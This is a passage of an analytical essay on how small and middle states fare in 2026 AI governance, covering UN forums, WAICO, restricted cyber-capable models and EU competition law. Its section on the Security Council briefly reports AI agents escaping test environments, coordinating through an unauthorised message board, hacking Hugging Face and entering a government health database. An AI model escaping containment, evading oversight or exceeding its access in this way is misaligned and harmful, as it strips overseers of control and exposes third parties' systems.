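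The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after months of consultations. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the protection of children as one of the most prominent themes. Few governments will argue against protecting children, and doing so demands far less of the leading states than limiting their most advanced models would.

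The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, which will be harder than writing a summary. The Center on International Cooperation argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it difficult to agree on anything substantial. A large state that cannot veto the text can still refuse to agree with it, and a common understanding on AI without the United States or China would not be worth much.

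Guterres said that 111 of the countries participating in the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined the seven most important international AI initiatives and found that only the members of the G7, a group of seven rich industrial democracies, belonged to all of them, while at least a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman (2026) cites that count in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, and he helped to produce it as the advisory body's principal researcher. A hearing is one kind of protection a weak state may want, and the Dialogue therefore offers it to states that had none.

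### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal about frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and the evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
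2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and report serious safety incidents to each other. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

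For now, the institution in the third demand resembles an IAEA whose inspectors have no legal mandate. The signatories only asked governments to explore creating it, and didn't say what it could do to a state that refused verification. They also didn't say who would make the testing in the first demand mandatory. In practice, that power lies with the governments of the countries where the companies are based or sell their products.

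Leaders or ministers from twenty states and the president of the European Commission signed first. By 20 November the number of states had grown to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The first group included very small countries such as Iceland, large economies such as Germany and Canada, and developing countries such as Kenya. It included none of the Security Council's five permanent members, and so neither the United States nor China, where the leading AI companies are.

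Some signatories have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, the United Arab Emirates buys large numbers of chips, and the European Union is a large market for AI products. But no signatory threatened to withhold anything if the companies or their governments ignored the appeal.

The breadth of support is still surprising, because many developing countries used to distrust the subject. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. She told Goldberg on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some developing countries had suspected "safety" was a way to block their access to AI, and feared another Non-Proliferation Treaty. She now sees much more agreement that governments should discuss safety and risk. The Call seems to address the old suspicion,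 since it asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

### The Security Council and the two leading powers

Two days after the Call, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, sent its foreign minister to chair. It argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

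The Council met after AI agents built by OpenAI, a leading American developer, escaped from their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The UN's Scientific Panel described the episode in a brief as the Assembly opened. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Associated Press reported that month that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American developer, had briefed the Council.

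The Panel's brief gave every government the same account of the attack, which is useful to governments without their own AI specialists. But the Panel had no authority to investigate. It reviews published research, and OpenAI and outside research organisations had published their reports in August, as Fortune reported at the time. The Panel would have had much less to review if OpenAI had kept quiet.

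The United States and China took opposite positions in the Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told the Council a year earlier that Washington rejected centralised international control of the technology. The American position matters more in the Council than in the Assembly. In principle the Council could order all states to report serious AI incidents, as it ordered them to embargo Iraq, but the United States could veto the order. The veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda, so the United States could not have used it to block the meeting.

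Three of the ten elected members in 2026, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had signed the Call. A seat on the Council lets a small state question the largest states in public and vote on the Council's decisions, but it does not help the small state pass a measure that a permanent member opposes.

The United States was willing to talk to China directly. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

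The United States made an arrangement with the one state whose AI programme could seriously threaten it and resisted commitments to everyone else, as realists would expect. Small states may still benefit, since a warning between the two governments could stop one of them from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But the arrangement covers only those two governments, so it gives Barbados no right to be told if an American agent breaks into a system there.

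### What Barbados asked for

Barbados, a Caribbean country of fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, some online, including ministers from Norway and Finland. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend. The agenda excluded military uses of AI.

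Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include common safety measures, standards and approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise implement these. He urged governments to develop it within a year and to establish credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends in December, so he will not be in office to press them.

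Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the framework would not be a treaty or regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome. The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

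Low-income countries need that investment. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Even if each of the six is in a different country, about three-quarters of the roughly 25 low-income countries have none. A government without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has entered its systems, let alone trace where it came from. An international rule on reporting incidents would help such a government less than it would help Australia's, unless the rule also required the developer to notify the victims.

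Testing is also unequal. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief the Scientific Panel published the day before the summit. A company that tests its model mainly in English can miss these failures, so a local test could protect people even if it never influenced the company's decision to release the model. Participants proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for shared regional pools of the processors that run AI. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, but both proposals still need donors.

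Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She called the switch a necessary "condition of the sale".

Liability rules would leave a small state with the same problem Antigua had. A Barbadian court could order an American company to pay, but if the company had no assets in Barbados, it could ignore the order unless an American court enforced it. Barbados could threaten to exclude the company from its market, but a large developer would lose little by leaving such a small market, and Barbadian businesses would lose the service.

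The kill switch is more realistic, because it requires only control over what happens inside Barbados. It could stop a faulty model from running a hospital's appointments or a bank's payments. It would not stop an attack from abroad, since an agent can break into a Barbadian bank even if no one in Barbados has bought it. And if a government had let its hospitals and banks depend on one model, using the switch would seriously disrupt them.

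A company could reject such a condition from Barbados alone at little cost, but not from a group of countries with a large combined market. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested something similar at the summit, arguing that developers should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined shortly afterwards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 16 Asian, 13 African, 5 Latin American and Caribbean, and 3 European members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include large countries such as Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and much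 smaller ones such as Laos, Lesotho and Dominica. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that by November there were 38 members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The broadcaster Vesti reported that the Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November.

Any state can join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whatever its political system. The organisation's priorities are training and research for countries with little AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Its functions also include harmonising technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

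Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they finished the paper a month before the signing. They scored how strongly each founding document stressed certain principles, from 0 to 1, and then calculated

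orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU's AI law −2. WAICO and the UN bodies received the top score for closing the global gap in AI, but none of the eight Western-led bodies and agreements did. The scores are based on stated aims, so they cannot show what an organisation will do, but they suggest why a poor country might sign. The researchers describe WAICO as an example of what Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call competitive regime creation, in which states unhappy with existing institutions create a new one to challenge the existing rules.

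Whether small members gain a say in WAICO depends mostly on its voting rules and funding. Guey and colleagues noted in June that nobody had defined who would fund the organisation or make its decisions. The founding agreement has since created a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, but SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing.

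China's power over the organisation would depend on the voting rule. With one vote each and a simple majority, twenty of the 38 members could outvote China. If the Council decided by consensus, any member could block a decision, including Lesotho and China. If votes followed contributions, as they followed quotas in the early Intelsat, China would almost certainly control the organisation. If members paid in the same proportions as they pay into the UN's regular budget, China would supply about three-quarters of the money and hold about three-quarters of the votes, enough to pass anything by itself even under a two-thirds rule.

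Even if members had equal votes, China's funding would give it influence. It could object to a decision by cutting its contribution, as the United States has threatened to do at the Food and Agriculture Organization. China also holds the official text of the agreement, which is a clerical job, and hosts the headquarters, which will probably affect whom the Secretariat hires and which companies it meets.

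So far the members' clearest gain is China's sponsorship. China has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from a Tsinghua research centre. That is fewer than forty places for each of the 130 or so countries that call themselves developing. Even forty trained officials could make a real difference to a government that has two or three people working on AI. But those officials would probably be most familiar with Chinese systems, and SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards by default.

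Shelter theory describes this exchange well, including the danger of dependence. A country whose ministries all run on one supplier's models has poor alternatives if that supplier raises its price or makes political demands.

A small state can reduce the danger by keeping two sponsors. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Call for Control and the WAICO agreement. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Two months later he signed a document asking UN members to explore another institution. This policy is sensible as long as neither Washington nor Beijing makes countries choose.

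### The five questions

The questions from the earlier cases apply here too, but most of these bodies have not yet made any rules that a dominant actor could break.

| Body | Role of the dominant actor | Can it block decisions? | What weaker members could withhold | Would others see a breach? | What weak states have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | The United States opposed the Panel's appointment | It has no veto, but its refusal would weaken any common understanding | Little except attendance | There are no duties to breach | A hearing and shared research |
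| Security Council | The United States and China are permanent members | Yes, except on procedure | Their votes, since seven of the ten elected members can stop a decision | The Council has ordered nothing on AI | A hearing, mainly for elected members |
| US-China dialogue | Both members are dominant actors | Either can end it | Nothing, because they are outside it | Perhaps only to the two governments | Possibly a lower risk of war by mistake |
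| Framework proposed at Bridgetown | The leading states would be free to ignore it | Each country would decide what to adopt | Access to their markets, if many acted together | Only if companies report incidents or outsiders test models | Appeals for investment |
| WAICO | China is founder, host and main sponsor | It depends on the Council's voting rules | Membership and support for Chinese standards | Its main functions set no limits on frontier models | Offers of training and technology |

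None of these bodies changes the payoffs in the repeated game much, because governments have not yet even agreed on what would count as a breach. WAICO's members have slightly more leverage than members of the other bodies, because they can withhold support that China wants in its rivalry with the United States. That might get them better terms from China, but it gives them no leverage over American companies.

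### Whether shared facts lead to rules

A realist would say that the dominant states have allowed whatever does little to limit their power. The United States tolerates discussion of AI but refuses international control, while China supports an organisation that could spread Chinese technology and standards. Chesterman, who is not a strict realist, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that nobody can separate the design of AI institutions from the distribution of power, and he counts private companies among the powerful because they decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. He writes that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they did not want to create an ambitious institution and had little money for one.

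Institutionalists can answer that binding rules usually come late, as the IAEA's broad inspections did. States need shared facts, a habit of reporting and a place for AI on the agenda before they can agree on rules, and 2026 brought progress on all three. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. Some developing countries that had been wary of the word "safety" signed an appeal for verification. The UN may deserve only part of the credit, since the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings would have alarmed governments anyway.

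Environmental treaties show that agreement on the facts can lead to rules quickly or hardly at all. In 1985 governments agreed to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, and two years later they signed the Montreal Protocol, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. The UN's climate panel has assessed the science of global warming since 1988, and he cites climate as a warning that action can remain difficult even when scientists largely agree. The United States wanted limits on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the largest American producer of them expected to sell the substitutes. Cutting fossil fuels threatened far more of the American economy. Evidence was necessary in both cases, but the strongest state's interests heavily influenced how governments responded to it.

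Chesterman also points out that the League, the UN and the IAEA all followed catastrophes. The Scientific Panel and the Dialogue may be worth having for that reason alone, because governments would have a body of experts and a forum ready to use after a serious AI accident. Small states would already have seats, whereas most of them had to wait for an invitation to Intelsat. But AI may develop too quickly for governments to respond this way, particularly if the accident or the decisive lead comes before the next round of talks.

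Incident reporting is probably the best early test of the two views. It would require much less of the United States than inspections or limits on training, and American officials have already agreed to discuss incidents with China. If institutionalists are right about the importance of interests and information, Washington should be willing to share some reports with other governments, because its companies' agents may enter their networks and it may need their warnings. If it continues to share reports only with China, which it fears, small countries will keep learning about incidents on their own territory from the company responsible or from the news.

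## States shut out of restricted AI models

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government with access could use it to look for flaws in its own networks before attackers found them. Most governments had no access, and no treaty entitled them to it.

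### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose the model's first users itself, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, all headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations received the model, as did American agencies such as the National Security Agency. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the few foreign recipients.

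In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model to about 120 organisations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials worried about security, but they also thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

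European governments had been asking for access since the spring. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems their banks used. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission to support access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

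OpenAI took advantage of the delay. In May it was already discussing access to its own cyber model with the Commission, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By early June Anthropic had offered ENISA access too, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. One issue was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while Europeans used its model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Some of the later delay may have come from European caution.

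### The order of 12 June

In June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, for general use. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

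Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The conservative outlet Human Events relayed a report that even G7 allies would not get the most advanced models (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026)). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option.

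The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became widely available again, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The order had also harmed the United States, because American customers lost both models too. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, the US government could block only foreigners and would have less reason to lift such restrictions.

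OpenAI was under similar pressure. On 26 June it said it was restricting its newest model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A second American supplier had helped the EU bargain with Anthropic but offered little protection against the US government.

### Access by December 2026

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement and about three months after Anthropic's offer. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It also had an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The Commission gained new powers over such models in August under the EU's AI law, but it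 has not said whether they influenced Anthropic.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may use Anthropic's Mythos 5 only for defence. By the time it got access, Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Neither side appears to have announced a change since.

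Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, yet the American order initially barred Australian security agencies from Mythos. In November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan criticised the decision and called for Australia to have priority access, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Australia cannot change the policy itself, but the policy may change because Trahan's party had just won a majority in Congress.

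### What a government loses without access

Countries without Mythos still benefit in part. When Microsoft fixes a flaw that the model found, users in Barbados can install the same update as users in the United States. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated serious or critical. Anthropic then added more organisations, many of which maintain software that others rely on.

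But these updates don't repair software that a government wrote for itself, and they show attackers where the flaw was. In 2017 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites the attack as a warning. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many users had not installed it. Governments with few security staff will have more trouble keeping up with fixes if AI models start finding thousands of flaws.

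Delay matters because any head start is short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. ENISA's three-month wait after the offer used up a quarter to half of that time.

Dependence on another state's AI model differs from a military threat. Ukraine and Denmark could cite promises by Russia and the United States, respectively, not to use force against them. The United States broke no comparable promise by withholding Mythos, and it attacked nobody. Any damage would come from criminals or a hostile state exploiting flaws that the victim had not found. The United States also had a legitimate reason for caution, since each new user gives thieves another possible way to steal a dangerous model.

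Defence pacts do not cover denial of access to an AI model, and no international body can order a company to grant it. The Security Council could try, but the United States has a veto. WTO rules let members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and the United States could block an adverse ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear appeals. A government shut out of a model therefore has to bargain for access, and its success depends on how well each side can manage without the other.

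### Specialising, aligning and hedging

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies for "middle powers", states with substantial resources but no AI industry to match America's or China's. These states can specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with one of the two leaders, share resources with other states, or hedge by using several suppliers. Events since the paper came out in February have tested all four strategies.

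The Netherlands has the strongest specialty, ASML's chipmaking machines, but the June order made no exception for Dutch citizens. A specialty protects a state only if the state can credibly threaten to withhold it or has traded it in advance for guaranteed access, as Chatham House recommends. The state also has to keep control of it. In 2014, Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

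The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States. It offered capital and energy, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. In return it received American investment and advanced models. But the June order also covered Emiratis. Australia and Britain have been close American allies for decades, and they too lacked reliable access to the newest model. Alignment improves a country's chances of access but does not entitle it to access.

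Japan hedges by combining American chips and cloud services with its own models. Its Noetra project has attracted 44 investors and is building models for robots and factories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The project plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it too depends on American export policy.

A hedging country can also keep Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off a copy that a government already holds. In January the head of Google DeepMind put Chinese developers about six months behind American ones. But Washington can weaken this fallback by slowing Chinese developers down. On 19 November it introduced licence requirements for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot might then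 need a year or more between major models instead of six months. The same rules require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, which is one of Chatham House's two examples of a country well placed to hedge.

Washington may also make countries choose sides. It leads Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether Washington sent it. Brookings points out that the wording could also cover projects among middle powers that don't involve China.

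### Pooled laboratories and their budgets

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The governments plan to pool publicly owned computing time in a consortium that other states can join. The consortium will own a non-profit laboratory that hires researchers, selects projects and divides the computing time among them.

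The founders put the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Germany's Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million of this over five years in money, computing time and engineering help.

The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, fewer than half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. It would be a large resource for university researchers, but training a frontier model would take far more.

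The laboratory is due to start in 2027 and will study models of the physical world, simulation, new training methods and tools for science. It could eventually reduce Europe's dependence if one of those methods proved better than today's. It is not trying to build a substitute for Mythos, so it would not help a government that lost access next year.

Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will probably invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings.

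| Programme or share sale | Amount | Time the five companies need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, first phase | More than €1 billion, partly in kind | About 15 hours |
| Some 30 other projects that companies presented in Paris | More than €3 billion | Nearly 2 days |
| EU "gigafactories" for AI computing | €30 billion, if private investors supply two-thirds | 18 days |
| InvestAI, the EU's wider investment target | €200 billion | 4 months |
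| Anthropic's share sale in November | $81.3 billion | 6 weeks |

Anthropic thus raised about 70 times EFAI's initial resources in one sale. The size of that sale comes from Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the figure for the 30 projects comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The comparison is rough, since the American companies also build data centres for other customers and the European sums cover several years. Spreading the European sums over those years makes the gap in yearly spending wider than the table suggests.

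Supporters of pooling answer that states would not have to match all of this spending. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries could split that cost and each pay for its own use. If training cost $3 billion, ten countries splitting it equally would pay $300 million each.

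The argument is sound but incomplete, because the final training run is only part of the cost. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts and staff, and they soon have to start on the next model. According to the essay, Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and American companies have nearly three-quarters. By the essay's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who have already left for American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to return.

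Apertus, a Swiss open-source language model, is an example of a cheaper kind of pooling. Public computing centres in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia run it for users alongside commercial providers, including Amazon's cloud service in Switzerland. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, present this arrangement as a template for international cooperation. If one provider left, the others could keep Apertus running, and no government could withdraw copies that people had already downloaded. But Taylor and Tan acknowledge that models like Apertus lag behind the frontier. A government can rely on Apertus to translate documents during a ban, but should not expect it to match Mythos at finding flaws.

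One proposal to close the gap is an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would train open models for everyone to build on. Its proponents estimate that companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada could then move up to 70 percent of their spending on initial training to other work. Airbus showed that European governments could jointly challenge a dominant American company, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. An AI coalition that took as long would not help governments worried about the next few years.

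Given the size of public budgets, a narrower aim seems more realistic. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for critical infrastructure, health care and other fields where buyers care who controls the system. Even that would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

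### What middle powers could withhold

Middle powers could also try to use their economic leverage to discourage the United States from excluding them. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, optics, materials and memory that American AI companies need. Other countries have energy, minerals or many customers.

ASML's machines are the hardest to replace, but withholding new ones would take effect slowly because existing factories would keep producing chips for some time. The June order, by contrast, cut off Mythos users the same evening. Refusing to service machines already in use would work faster, but it would hurt ASML's main customers in Taiwan and South Korea, two places the Netherlands would want on its side. Washington could also retaliate against ASML directly, since American export rules already cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology.

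Minerals have worked as leverage at least once. In 2025, after China restricted exports of rare earths, the United States lifted a licence requirement that had stopped Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China. The US commerce secretary linked the two decisions. But China refines most of the world's rare earths, and no middle power has comparable control over a mineral that American industry needs as urgently.

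Supplying energy to a data centre gives a host country more influence once the centre is built, because the developer then has billions of dollars of equipment there and can't easily look for power elsewhere. Iceland had similar leverage with the Keflavik base. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training its models, and Australia would do best to get a written promise of access to them before approving the site. The US government would also have to sign, because it could otherwise override the company's promise with an export order.

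States can combine their data and markets more easily. A hospital system that controls millions of medical records can choose which developers may train models on them, and governments can agree to buy only from suppliers that guarantee continued service. Such conditions are less disruptive than a boycott because governments can keep using the models while they negotiate. They work best for public purchases, since private companies will usually want the best model regardless of what their government advises.

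Brookings warns against treating these assets as weapons. It argues that mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint, and that threats would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. That advice is prudent while access continues, but a state that had ruled out withholding anything would have little to bargain with if Washington cut off its access again.

### Why a coalition might break up

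The sceptical argument is that Washington can break up a coalition by offering each member a better deal than it would get by staying. Suppose five suppliers agree to withhold their products until the United States guarantees everyone access, and the plan fails if any one of them gives in. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing a private offer, the chance that all five hold out is 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it falls to 33 percent.

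The offers don't need to be generous, because the members need different things. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for their defence, the Emirates want chips, and Britain wants early access to new models for its testers. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica before the EU did, and France initially opposed the EU joining. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain was not among the first twenty states to sign the Call for Control. Within Europe, governments compete over who will host data centres and whose companies will lead.

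A coalition would also have less leverage over the United States than its members' assets suggest. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told Axios that no country is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration hesitate. A small state that joined a boycott would risk losing its current access in the hope of a guarantee later.

A coalition would be more durable if members lost something by leaving. Brookings proposes binding agreements under which members buy from each other's companies, so a departing state's companies would lose customers. The EU's common trade policy already stops members from making separate tariff deals, but no such rule covers access to AI models, so one member could accept a private offer while the others waited.

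Such an offer would do less damage if the state that accepted it could share what it learned. A British or Dutch agency with access to a restricted model could warn its partners about flaws in the software they all use, unless the developer's terms forbade it. Existing links between cyber agencies make this easier than a joint boycott, and Chatham House suggests using them to share threat information and support emergency teams across borders. Members of such a coalition would give up very little, so Washington would find it harder to persuade them to leave with offers of their own access. Sharing information could reduce the harm from exclusion, but it would not give excluded members access to the model.

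## European Union law and smaller AI developers

It is harder for a dominant actor to divide the European Union over the rules of its own market of about 450 million people than to divide a coalition bargaining for access to AI models. The EU's 27 governments pass most market laws by qualified majority, so no single government can veto them, and they accept the rulings of a common court. The European Commission can order a company to change its conduct and fine it for refusing. If institutionalists are right that shared rules can protect weaker parties, the effect should be clearest in the EU.

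The Commission can decide competition cases without a vote of member governments. It consults national competition authorities, but their opinion does not bind it. Ireland, where Meta, Google and other American companies have their European headquarters, therefore can't block a decision against them. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty allows a company to be dominant but not to abuse that position. In December 2025 the Commission began applying this article to a dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service.

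### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Businesses can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which an airline might use to answer passengers. Developers of AI assistants also used it, so that people could chat with an assistant without installing another app. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*).

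On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that barred general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. Businesses such as airlines and shops could still use AI to serve their customers. After the ban took full effect on 15 January 2026, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp in most of Europe.

The ban affected OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, but also much smaller developers. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, named the assistants Luzia and Poke as examples (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Complainants to the Commission included the French start-up Agentik, a Spanish rival and Poke's developer, according to GDN Online. Half of the complainants were American.

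Meta argued that WhatsApp was not an important route to customers for AI assistants, and that the assistants' traffic put technical pressure on its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

### The Italian and European orders

Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November 2025 it extended the case to the new terms. On 24 December it announced interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) states that Meta had to suspend the terms immediately because the ban might do irreparable harm to competition.

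The Commission had opened its own case on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. Meta then changed its terms several times.

| Date | Step | Position of rival assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | Italy orders Meta to suspend the ban | Meta must allow them in Italy |
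| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes full effect | Excluded in the rest of the EEA |
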